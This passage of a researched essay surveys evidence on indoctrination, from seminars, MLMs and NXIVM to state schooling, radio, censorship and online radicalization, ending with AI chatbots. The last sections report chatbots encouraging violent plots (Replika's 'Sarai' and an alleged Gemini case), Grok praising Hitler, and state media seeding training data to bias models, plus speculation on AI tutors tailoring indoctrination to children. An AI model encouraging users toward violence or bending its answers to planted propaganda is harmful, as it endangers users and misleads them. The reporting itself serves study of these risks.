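With groups of that size, a simple comparison reliably detects only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so the study could have missed smaller lasting effects. A difference of half a standard deviation would move an average person to roughly the 69th percentile. People also chose whether to attend, and Yechiel Klar and others on the same team found that those who signed up were more distressed than their peers and already held values closer to the Forum's. A participant who sounded like a convert afterwards may therefore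 have sounded much the same before.

A trial in a US federal prison, described in *Large Group Awareness Trainings* (Langone, 1998), avoided that problem. Of 313 inmates who volunteered for est, the researchers randomly chose 150 to take it and put the rest on a waiting list. The graduates improved somewhat on psychological questionnaires, but not on physiological measures or in their conduct, which the researchers followed for a year through incident reports and work performance. Langone, a prominent critic of cults, considered this one of the best-designed studies and did not claim that est had made the inmates worse.

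A 2022 trial had more favorable results. Ariel Ganz and colleagues at Stanford randomly assigned 45 people either to a six-day event run by American motivational speaker Tony Robbins or to keeping a gratitude journal. Depressed participants who went to the event reported large improvements six weeks later. The trial was small, and its main results again came from questionnaires filled in by people who knew which group they were in.

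Participants usually say that the training changed their lives, and most are probably sincere. In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross showed how people can come to believe this even when a course doesn't work. They randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. The course did not raise grades, but afterwards the students who took it remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, and so believed they had improved. A seminar that spends days on how badly its participants have been living gives them much more reason to remember their past as worse than it seemed then.

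### Psychiatric harm

*Psychiatric disturbances associated with Erhard Seminars Training* (1977) describes five patients who developed psychotic symptoms, such as delusions and paranoia, after taking est. Only one had a psychiatric history. Case reports can't show how common such breakdowns are, or whether est caused them. In *Observations on 67 patients who took Erhard Seminars Training* (1978), a psychiatrist judged that, of 49 patients who took est while in therapy with him, 30 had responded well and 19 had not changed.

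Morton Lieberman interviewed more than 300 participants in two groups, one of them from Lifespring. In *Effects of large group awareness training on participants' psychiatric status* (1987), he reported a few stress reactions and no psychiatric casualties. Finding no casualties among 300 people rules out a rate much above 1 percent, but a rate just below 1 percent would still have meant thousands of casualties among Lifespring's claimed 400,000 graduates.

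### How Amway works on identity

Amway, one of the largest multilevel marketing companies, sells household goods and nutritional supplements through self-employed distributors. It can't order them to work, so it depends on their wanting to. Pratt (2000), in *The good, the bad, and the ambivalent*, studied the distributors from the inside and found two sets of practices.

Pratt used "sensebreaking" for practices that weaken the meaning people find in their present lives. In "dream building", a recruit describes the house he wants or the time he wants with his children, and his sponsor (the distributor who recruited him) asks whether his job will ever provide it. A recruit who arrived fairly content now sees a gap between who he is and who he could be. "Sensegiving" then fills that gap by teaching him, through meetings, recordings and his sponsor's advice, to think of himself as a business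 owner.

This resembles Schein's unfreezing and changing, except that it relies on discontent instead of hunger. It also often fails. Distributors came to identify with Amway when both sets of practices worked. When either failed, they drifted away, turned against the company or continued to have mixed feelings about it. An ethnography can't show how many ended up in each group.

### What participants earn

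In 2023, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, reviewed income statements published by 70 multilevel marketing companies. *Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosure Statements* (Hudson, Dickey et al., 2024) reports the results. The staff could work out from 27 of the statements how many participants had received no money from the company, and in 17 of those it was more than half. For 33 companies, they could calculate at least a minimum share of participants who received $1,000 or less in a year.

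| Minimum share of participants paid $1,000 or less | Companies |
|---|---|
| 90 percent or more | 7 |
| 75 to 90 percent | 12 |
| 50 to 75 percent | 13 |
| Under 50 percent | 1 |

Most of these figures leave out expenses, so a participant paid $900 may have lost money. Some also leave out what participants earned by reselling products. Truth in Advertising, a watchdog group, found a similar result when it reviewed 60 statements. Where it could calculate overall earnings, more than 80 percent of distributors made $1,000 or less, according to *FTC staff urge MLMs not to rely on industry income disclosure guidance*.

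The industry replies that many participants never wanted an income. The Direct Selling Association, its trade body, counted 14.6 million American participants in 2022 and classed 7.9 million of them as only wanting products at a discount. Hudson and colleagues doubted this, because another 33.1 million people had joined as "preferred customers", a category meant for discount buyers. Some participants surely joined for the discount, but the association gave no evidence that all 7.9 million had.

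The statements were often misleading. One company calculated "monthly income" by multiplying a participant's weekly checks by 4.33 and ignoring the weeks without any, so a person paid $100 once in a month would appear to have earned $433.

### Why people stay after losing money

Many people don't stay long. At one company in the FTC staff's sample, participants who earned nothing in 2021 had typically been in the business for about a year, compared with more than five years for those who earned over $200,000. People who keep losing money tend to drop out, so a newcomer at a convention mostly meets people who have done better.

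Money already spent is one reason some participants stay. One told the FTC that after buying a $1,000 starter pack, she was encouraged to buy more each month to keep her rank. If she stops, she loses what she has paid for. Economists call such spending a sunk cost, which should not affect decisions about the future but does. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported an experiment in which a theater randomly gave some season-ticket buyers a discount. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season. The difference faded in the second half, but participants who buy every month keep adding new sunk costs.

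Participants also blame themselves. In 64 of the 70 statements, companies attributed income to personal qualities such as skill and hard work. One company promised that "the harder you work, the more money you will earn". None plainly warned that a market can have too many sellers. In the 1970s, an FTC judge examined the claims of Koscot, a cosmetics company that spoke of 400,000 beauty advisors each earning over $8,000 a year. This would have required $8.6 billion in annual sales, when all companies together sold $5.1 billion of such products, so no amount of effort could have made the promises true for everyone. But a woman who blames her own laziness has no reason to complain to the company, and a good reason to try again. The seminars' teaching about personal responsibility protects the seminars from complaints in the same way.

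Friendship is another reason sellers stay. Pratt and Rosa (2003), in *Transforming work-family conflict into commitment in network marketing organizations*, studied three companies that treated fellow sellers as family and drew sellers' real families into the work. Work that had kept a seller away from her husband could then become something they did together. A seller who has recruited her sister and her neighbor also has to tell them she was wrong if she quits.

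### NXIVM

NXIVM, based near Albany, New York, combined paid seminars with a sales network and later added personal control like that of an abusive partner. Keith Raniere, who founded it with Nancy Salzman in 1998, had previously run a multilevel buying club that closed after several states investigated it. About 16,000 people took NXIVM's courses, which lasted up to sixteen long days and cost thousands of dollars. Students wore colored sashes to show their rank, and rose by taking more courses and recruiting new students. Some earned commissions. In sessions called "explorations of meaning", coaches traced a student's emotional reactions back to childhood and learned a great deal about the student in the process.

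In 2015 Raniere started a secret group within NXIVM called DOS, which members presented to other women as a sisterhood for self-improvement. Before she heard the details, a recruit had to hand over "collateral", such as nude photographs or damaging accusations against her family. She then became the "slave" of the woman who had recruited her and had to recruit slaves of her own, so DOS grew the way a sales network does. Members answered messages at any hour and ate very little, and several let others brand them with a symbol containing Raniere's initials. Many did not know that he led the group. In 2020 a court sentenced him to 120 years in prison.

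DOS had around a hundred members, less than 1% of the people who had taken a course. The courses gave Raniere trusting, committed students to choose from, and the collateral made it dangerous for them to refuse. Most of the other 16,000 took a seminar and left, as most of the Unification Church's workshop guests did.

### Coaches and scripts made of software

Much of the work around a seminar is scripted talk, and businesses have begun to automate it. By 2025, Robbins and the British dating coach Matthew Hussey were selling subscriptions to chatbots trained on their own material, and the startup Delphi was building similar chatbots for other coaches. Rallyware sells multilevel marketing firms software that uses AI to suggest what each distributor should do next.

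Some evidence suggests that software can coach people. In 2022 Nicky Terblanche and colleagues reported two ten-month randomized trials, one with human coaches and one with a chatbot. Students with either kind of coach reached their goals more than students without one, and by the end the chatbot had done as well as the humans. The students had chosen their own goals, so the trials don't show that a chatbot could give anyone new ones.

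Sellers also use AI to attract buyers. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, alleging that it used false promises of earnings to sell business coaching and the right to resell its sales software. Some buyers lost as much as $250,000, according to the complaint.

An est trainer taught 250 people the same course, while a chatbot can hold a separate conversation with each customer about her divorce or her debts. An Amway sponsor already tailors his pitch by asking about a recruit's dreams, but nobody has measured whether tailoring wins more people than a standard pitch. Reaching large numbers was never difficult because unpaid volunteers did much of the work, so AI would mainly save them time on the telephone.

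These methods don't require physical control over people, so they are easy to copy, but the controlled studies found little lasting change from them. The testimonials may be the easiest part to reproduce, because a developer who trains a chatbot on its users' approval rewards it for leaving people pleased with the experience, which is what est did best.

The crowd is harder for a chatbot to replace. A participant in the Landmark Forum watches a stranger weep, hears hundreds of people applaud and may be next at the microphone. Landmark and Robbins have run their events by video since the pandemic, so participants don't have to share a building, but they still have an audience of other people. A user who confesses to a chatbot alone knows that nobody else heard.

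A friend who recruits can draw on years of trust that an unfamiliar chatbot lacks, so friends are more likely to recruit with AI's help than to be replaced by it. A distributor can give a program her contact list and old messages, and have it write to her cousin in her style the week after he loses his job.

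## Schools, broadcasting and censorship

Seminar companies have to find customers, but a government can require every child to attend school, take over radio stations and block foreign news, and it can do so for decades. Researchers can't randomly assign children to a dictatorship, but sometimes a border, a birth date or a range of hills determines who receives the government's message. Economists call these cases natural experiments. They provide the comparison groups that studies of prisons and sects mostly lacked.

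### Children of the Third Reich

The Nazis, who ruled Germany from 1933 to 1945, rewrote the school curriculum around race and made the Hitler Youth compulsory. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects by comparing Germans by decade of birth in national surveys from 1996 and 2006. Attitudes toward Jews generally improved from one generation to the next, so if people who were children under the Nazis differ from both those born before them and those born after, their childhood is the likely reason.

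Half a century after the Nazi regime fell, Germans who had grown up under it were more likely than others to hold extreme anti-Semitic views. Voigtländer and Voth counted as "committed anti-Semites" those who gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10 percent of people born in the 1930s met this definition, more than double the share in the decades on either side. After adjusting for education and other differences, their share was 5.8 percentage points above the 3.6 percent among everyone else. On that estimate, a Nazi childhood accounts for extreme anti-Semitism in about six of every hundred of them. The gap shrinks to 3.9 points if the comparison includes only people born before 1950. Milder anti-Semitism was also higher among those born in the 1930s, by roughly 0.3 standard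 deviations on the average of seven questions.

People born in the 1920s had more years of Nazi schooling, but among them only the women were unusually likely to hold extreme views, which fits the theory badly. Voigtländer and Voth explain this by arguing that many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. They found fewer surviving men of that age in places with a record of anti-Semitic activity, which supports their explanation. The youngest members of the 1930s group were only six when the war ended, so the bombing, the defeat and their parents' resentment afterwards may have shaped them too.

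Nazi indoctrination worked best where anti-Semitism was already common. Voigtländer and Voth measured earlier local prejudice by the vote share of anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Their estimates imply that being born in the 1930s added about 4 percentage points to the share of extremists in a town where those parties had won no votes, and about 8 points where they had won a tenth of the vote.

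Radio ownership, cinema seats and Nazi party membership did not predict where the effect was larger, so the study concluded by elimination that schools and youth organizations were mainly responsible. It could not compare districts with and without Nazi schools, because every district had them.

### A new politics textbook in China

A textbook reform in China allowed a cleaner test of schooling. Between 2004 and 2010 the government replaced its high-school politics textbooks, a few provinces at a time, with the declared aim of shaping students' views. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. In each province, the last students to use the old books and the first to use the new ones started high school a year apart, so they were almost the same age and had lived through the same events. The researchers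 compared these two groups, then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces that had not switched that year. This method, called difference in differences, removes the effect of nationwide changes.

Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought China more democratic and were more skeptical of free markets. The shifts were 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, enough to move an average student to between the 54th and 58th percentile. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people without a belief who adopted it because of the message. The median across all questions was 8 percent, compared with 3 to 8 percent in an earlier study of how Fox News affected American voters. The effect was about as large for the oldest students, who had left school almost four years earlier, as for the youngest.

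Some evidence suggests that the students did more than remember the right answers. Those who had used the new books were less likely to say they had invested in stocks or bonds, which exams don't ask about. They also did not report more trust in banks or foreign investors, as they might have if they were just trying to sound agreeable.

Some of the government's aims failed. The new textbooks were supposed to make students care more about the environment, but if anything students cared less, perhaps because the books said little about it. Students did not feel significantly closer to ethnic minorities or more Chinese, and their political activity hardly changed. It's unclear whether the results would hold elsewhere in China, because Peking University admits the students who learn textbooks best but also has a reputation for attracting liberal critics of the government.

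### East Germans after reunification

After 1945, the line between the occupying armies largely decided which Germans would live under Communism. Reunification in 1990 let researchers compare the two populations under one government. Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that East Germans favored redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for economic incentives. The difference was larger among older people, who had spent longer under Communism. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to say that the state should provide for groups such as the sick, the old and the unemployed.

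Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln expected the gap between East and West Germans to close in one to two generations. It narrowed quickly at first, then almost stopped narrowing. In the 2017 wave of the same survey, East Germans were still about 10 points more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for the sick. Young people born to eastern parents after reunification also tended to favor a larger role for the state, including those who had moved west.

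Critics object that the two regions already differed before the war, and that the millions who left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961 were probably those who liked Communism least. The stronger effect among older people only partly answers these objections. A bigger problem for studying indoctrination is that the gap may have little to do with teaching. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from an American economics research organization, quotes the researchers' alternative explanation, that East Germans' views may be "simply due to becoming used to an intrusive public sector".

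The East German state also taught Marxism-Leninism and loyalty to the Party, with much less success. Protesters brought down the government in 1989, and the renamed ruling party won only about 16 percent of the vote in the free election of March 1990. People kept the expectation that the state would provide for them, which the party had taught and daily life had confirmed, but most of them rejected the party itself.

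School policy can also produce the opposite of what a government wants. After the First World War, several American states banned teaching in German. The political scientist Vasiliki Fouka found that German-Americans who went to school under the bans in Ohio and Indiana were later more likely to marry within their own group and to give their children German names.

### Radio

A town's radio reception depends on its distance from the transmitter and the hills in between, which have little to do with its politics. Researchers can therefore compare towns that happened to get good reception with similar towns that didn't.

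*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) examines how radio affected support for the Nazis before and after Hitler took power. Until early 1933, political news on the radio leaned against the Nazis, and they won fewer votes where reception was good. The Nazis then took control of the stations, and within a month the difference had disappeared. Later, radio helped them recruit party members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But the broadcasts increased anti-Semitic acts most where anti-Semitism had a long history, and reduced them where there had been little.

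Voigtländer and Voth found that radio made no difference, but they measured what people who had been children under the Nazis still believed in old age. Adena and colleagues counted what adults did at the time, and some of those who joined the party or denounced a neighbor were probably after a job or the neighbor's shop.

David Yanagizawa-Drott studied the radio station that urged Hutus to kill Tutsis in 1994 by comparing Rwandan villages where hills blocked its signal to different degrees. He attributed about 10 percent of participation in the genocide, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to its broadcasts. Much of the effect came from violence spreading between neighboring villages. Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed convicted killers, gives radio a smaller role, because most of them said other men had come to their homes to recruit them.

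### Students who could read the foreign press and didn't

Propaganda should work better when people can't hear anything else, and China blocks many foreign news sites. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people can get around the block. From 2015 to 2017 they ran an experiment with at least 1,400 university students in Beijing. They gave a randomly chosen group free software to bypass the censorship and followed all the students for 18 months.

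Free access alone had almost no effect, because the students didn't seek out politically sensitive news. A second group got the same software and, for four months, small payments for answering quizzes about articles in the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They learned more about current events, became more pessimistic about the economy and more skeptical of the government, and were more likely to plan to leave China. Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship and so has an interest in the result, reports that the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes. By the end, 23 percent of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves. They passed on little of what they had learned.

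The experiment implies that censorship can work even when people could get around it. Most people don't try because they have never found a reason to, and a few months of small rewards were enough to give these students one. The students had gone through Chinese schools yet changed their minds fairly easily, which suggests that some of what the schools taught them had lasted because nothing contradicted it.

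### When it works

The most consistent finding is that indoctrination works better where people already agree with it. Nazi schooling produced more extremists in towns that were already hostile to Jews, and Nazi radio backfired in towns that weren't. Having no rival messages also matters, since the effect of radio in Germany reversed as soon as control of the stations changed. The Peking University survey complicates this second point, because the textbooks changed the views of students who followed foreign media about as much as those of students who didn't.

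The effects of youth and repeated exposure are harder to separate. The strongest Nazi effect appeared among people who were children at the time, but the strongest Communist effect appeared among old people, who had lived under the system longest. Three years of politics lessons shifted attitudes a little, and decades of life in East Germany shifted them a good deal. But in all these cases, most people's views stayed where they would have been anyway, even though the governments had reached everybody.

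### Chatbots built under censorship

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard tells developers to test a model on at least 500 questions it should refuse and make sure it refuses 95 percent of them. It also calls for at least 500 questions that the model must normally answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and allows it to refuse no more than 5 percent. Developers therefore can't comply by having the model refuse every sensitive question, and have to train it to give acceptable answers.

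Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They reported in 2026 that DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to answer about a third of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused under 3 percent. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and contain more errors. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The center belongs to a rival government, but its finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

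Retraining can remove some of this censorship. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on around 300 censored topics, and released the result. Few users would do this themselves, just as few of the students in Chen and Yang's study went looking for foreign news.

State media also influence language models that no censor supervises. Developers train these models on huge collections of web pages, and a government that publishes a lot of free text can supply many of those pages. Hannah Waight and colleagues (2025) found that between 1 and 2 percent of the Chinese-language documents in a widely used open collection matched state-coordinated news, many times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. When they further trained an open model on such texts, its answers became more favorable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also described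 that government more favorably when asked in Chinese than in English.

Russia's attempt to do this on purpose seems to have achieved less. In March 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that, a third of the time, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues then tested four chatbots with different questions and found such claims in only 5 percent of answers, mostly on obscure subjects where the chatbots had little else to draw on.

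All of these studies measured what the models write. No published study seems to have established whether people who use a censored chatbot for a year come to think differently.

### A political tutor for every child

In 2019 the Chinese Communist Party launched Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that awards points for reading about Xi Jinping's ideas and taking quizzes on them. Many employers and schools expected people to earn a set number of points, and programmers soon wrote tools that clicked through the articles automatically. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that a research institute under China's internet regulator had built a chatbot trained on "Xi Jinping Thought". Chinese universities now use AI assistants in their compulsory political courses.

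Other governments are buying AI tutors without any stated political purpose. In December 2025, El Salvador agreed to bring Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to more than a million pupils. Five months earlier, Grok had praised Hitler in public posts after a change to its instructions, and xAI had apologized.

Trials of AI tutors have measured what pupils learn, but nobody appears to have published a similar trial measuring political beliefs. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary-school pupils who spent six weeks in an after-school program with a chatbot and a teacher gained about 0.3 standard deviations on a test. Better teaching might also affect political beliefs. The word "election" appeared 120 times in the new Chinese textbooks, up from twice in the old ones, and students who had read the new ones knew more about village elections and thought China was more democratic.

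Schools already reach nearly every child, so an AI tutor adds little in scale, but it could make changing what pupils are taught much faster. Chinese provinces switched textbooks only after training teachers and preparing materials, which took six years across the country. A ministry that controls an AI tutor could change its lessons for every pupil overnight.

Fitting the lesson to the child might matter more. A textbook is the same in every home, and the German evidence suggests that the same message can convince one family's child and put off another's. After two years of conversations with a girl, an AI tutor could take into account that the Party took her grandfather's farm, and avoid the subject or raise it with sympathy. If indoctrination depends on agreement at home, a tutor that can imitate such agreement should do better than a textbook. This is a guess, since nobody has tried it.

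Private conversations with an AI tutor could make indoctrination more or less effective. In a class of forty, a pupil with a doubt usually keeps it to himself, so the teacher cannot respond. A tutor could draw out the doubt, as the Chinese study groups did, but without an audience. It could also answer at once, which would give the pupil less reason to look for another answer. But privacy also weakens conformity, as it did in Asch's experiments, and the tutor has no classmates to reinforce what it says. A child who suspects that the school reads the conversations will also learn to ask only safe questions.

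Political schooling relies on compulsion, though not on imprisonment. Pupils study politics because the law keeps them in school and an exam decides their future. Without that, a political tutor would have to compete with games and friends, and pupils might avoid it, as some people avoided reading Xuexi Qiangguo by paying for software to do it for them. If China introduces such tutors province by province, as it did the textbooks, economists could measure their effect in the same way, provided the government lets them survey the students.

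## Online radicalization and conspiracy movements without leaders

Many people now come to extreme beliefs online without the set curriculum or compulsory attendance of a school. They choose what to watch, talk to others who chose the same things, and can close the page whenever they like. No organization admits them, and often none knows their names. Of all the precedents, this one involves the least force and the fewest staff, so it gives the best idea of how far beliefs can move without either.

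### How a crowd wrote a doctrine

On October 28, 2017, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan announced that the authorities would arrest Hillary Clinton two days later. The writer soon began signing posts "Q" and claimed to be an official with a high security clearance. Nearly 5,000 posts followed over the next three years, most of them questions or fragments. Followers combined them with older rumors into a doctrine known as QAnon, which held that Satan-worshipping child abusers controlled the government and the media, and that Donald Trump would soon have them rounded up in "the Storm". In 2022 two teams of linguists compared the posts with writing by possible authors. Both teams pointed to Paul Furber, a South African software developer who had been an early promoter of Q, and Ron Watkins, who ran the message board Q later used. Both men denied being Q.

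Q's followers did the teaching, whoever Q was. They called Q's posts "crumbs" and the people who pieced them together "bakers". YouTube hosts explained the resulting theories to audiences who had never visited 4chan, and some hosts made money from it.

Reed Berkowitz, a game designer, compared QAnon to games whose players hunt for clues in the real world. Unlike a game's clues, Q's fragments had no solution, so any connection a follower noticed could count as a discovery. A 2020 experiment by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues suggests why such discoveries might be convincing. They had 300 people rate the truth of statements that came with an anagram to solve. People rated even false statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, and the effect was strongest when the answer came in a flash of insight. Members of Chinese study groups also had to work out for themselves how the doctrine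 applied, but a cadre was there to correct them.

QAnon followers rewarded each other for bold interpretations. In a 2021 study of 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people, William Brady and colleagues found that users who got more likes and shares than usual for an outraged post were more likely to express outrage later. Likes reward what someone writes, whether or not he believes it, just as food in the Korean camps rewarded signatures. But a QAnon follower could stop posting without going hungry, so those who kept posting probably enjoyed it.

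Followers could also reject what Q told them. Many believed that John F. Kennedy Jr., who had died in a plane crash in 1999, was secretly alive and would return as Trump's ally. When asked about this in December 2018, Q said no, but many of them still believed it.

### After the predictions failed

Clinton was not arrested, and the Storm never came. Q had written that "disinformation is necessary", so followers could explain away any false prediction as a trick on the enemy. Many expected mass arrests at Joe Biden's inauguration on January 20, 2021. When the ceremony went ahead normally, Watkins told them to go back to their lives. Some did, while others moved the date to March 4.

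Psychologists have often said that failed prophecies strengthen belief. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study of a small American group that expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucers. In 2025 Thomas Kelly, working from newly opened archives, argued that the group had soon broken up and that its leader had recanted. QAnon is a poor test of the idea because Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to it in January 2021, so followers who stopped posting may still have believed.

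### What the surveys measure

In March 2021 the American polling institute PRRI found that 15 percent of Americans agreed that Satan-worshipping pedophiles control the country's government, media and finance. It classed 14 percent as QAnon believers, based on that statement and two others: that a storm would soon sweep away the elites, and that patriots might have to resort to violence. By 2023 the share of believers had risen to 23 percent, although Q had hardly posted since 2020.

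The doctrine may have spread without its author, but PRRI's 15 percent is weak evidence of that. None of the three statements mentions Q, and a Christian who expects divine judgment or a voter who despises politicians might agree with some of them. When Joseph Uscinski, Adam Enders and colleagues asked people about QAnon by name, they found much lower and fairly stable support. Some people also agree with almost any statement a pollster reads out, and Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts showed in 2023 that this can inflate estimates of conspiracy belief by up to 50 percent. Correcting for that much inflation would lower PRRI's 15 percent to 10.

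### Does YouTube radicalize its viewers?

Many people blame online radicalization on recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what each user sees next. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) offered some support. It traced users' comments over the years and found that many users had moved from milder channels to more extreme ones, though comments alone can't show what caused the move.

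Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 to study what people actually watched. Only about one user in two thousand belonged to the far-right audience in a given month. That audience shrank slightly, though far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 to 0.30 percent. Viewers did not drift toward more extreme videos during a session, and those who watched far-right videos also read far-right websites.

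Those records did not include the recommendations that people ignored. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension to log both the videos watched by 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020 and the recommendations shown to them. Only 6 percent of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6 percent accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on such channels. The heaviest viewers tended to have scored high on hostility to women in a survey two years earlier. About half of the views came through links from outside YouTube.

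Chen and colleagues also defined a "rabbit hole" as following a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened in 0.01 percent of video visits and to 3 percent of participants. They call the figure a lower bound. If the 3 percent rate held for all of YouTube's American users, it would amount to several million people, although a single visit falls far short of a conversion.

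Audits with automated accounts have been less reassuring. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) argued that records of real viewing can't separate the algorithm's influence from the viewer's own choices, so it used accounts trained to imitate people of different political leanings. According to *A survey on impacts of recommender systems* (2024), the accounts trained on far-right videos got more recommendations from extremist and conspiratorial channels. The survey also describes audits in which YouTube steered users toward mainstream videos.

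The two kinds of study disagree partly because neither shows what the same person would have watched without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four bots that first watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One bot then continued with the videos that person had chosen, while the other three picked only from YouTube's recommendations. These three ended up watching less partisan videos on average, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. So a far-right viewer does get far-right recommendations, as the audits found, but they are milder than what he would choose himself.

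This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was pulling ordinary viewers to extremes in the early 2020s. It is less informative about earlier years, because YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and no comparable experiment exists from before then. Those earlier recommendations may also have helped form the tastes that the later studies counted as the viewer's own.

### Changing the feed on Facebook and X

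None of the YouTube studies tested whether viewers' opinions changed. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook, ran experiments that did. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) followed 23,377 consenting users for three months. For some users, the researchers reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from about 54 to 36 percent. They found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

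A companion experiment replaced the algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from George Washington University. A third experiment removed reshared posts. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that neither change affected political attitudes.

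On X, formerly Twitter, researchers working without the company did find that reordering feeds affects polarization. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week in the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved these posts up or down in users' feeds. The 1,256 participants then rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 points colder. The study, published in *Science* in 2025, equates this with about three years of change in American attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five other ways of reordering feeds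 on Facebook, X and Reddit and also found a significant effect on polarization.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm on 4,965 users over seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm moved to the right on current issues. For example, they were 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off had no effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still reached them in the chronological feed. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggested that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identity.

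This asymmetry could account for the null results at Meta, since those experiments only took things away from people who had used the algorithm for years. It can't explain Piccardi's result, because hiding hostile posts did warm people's feelings. The amount of politics in the feed may explain more. Political posts made up about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, but about a third of what Piccardi's participants saw, partly because the researchers screened out people whose feeds contained little politics.

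The findings also conflict less than the headlines suggest. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or larger, and Gauthier and colleagues found an overall shift of 0.12. Nyhan and colleagues therefore could not rule out an effect on Facebook slightly smaller than the one on X.

An algorithm can shift opinion without favoring either side. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) studied real users' Twitter feeds and found that right-leaning accounts were more visible. This was more consistent with those accounts posting agitating content, or getting attention from the platform's owner, Elon Musk, than with the algorithm favoring their politics. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in controlled experiments that ranking posts by engagement and personalizing the rankings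 made audiences more polarized and led them to consume more extreme content.

The results of these experiments are all averages over thousands of people, most of whom nobody could radicalize. None of the experiments would have detected a feed that pushed one user in ten thousand toward violence.

### Chatbots that encourage a plot

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. Sarai had encouraged him when he described his plan. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats the case as evidence that chatbots can radicalize people. A court sentenced him to nine years in 2023, and the judge found that he had thought about killing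 before he became psychotic. Sarai seems to have acted more like a friend who agreed with everything than like a recruiter.

The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. They allege that Google's chatbot Gemini claimed to love him, convinced him that federal agents were watching him, and in September 2025 sent him to attack a truck at Miami's airport. The truck never came, and he died by suicide soon afterwards. Google said the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models are not perfect. No court had tested either account when the article appeared.

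Extremists have also made their own chatbots. In early 2024 the far-right social network Gab released a collection of them, including one that impersonated Hitler. Little is known about who uses such bots, and anyone who seeks out a Hitler chatbot probably has some sympathy for him already.

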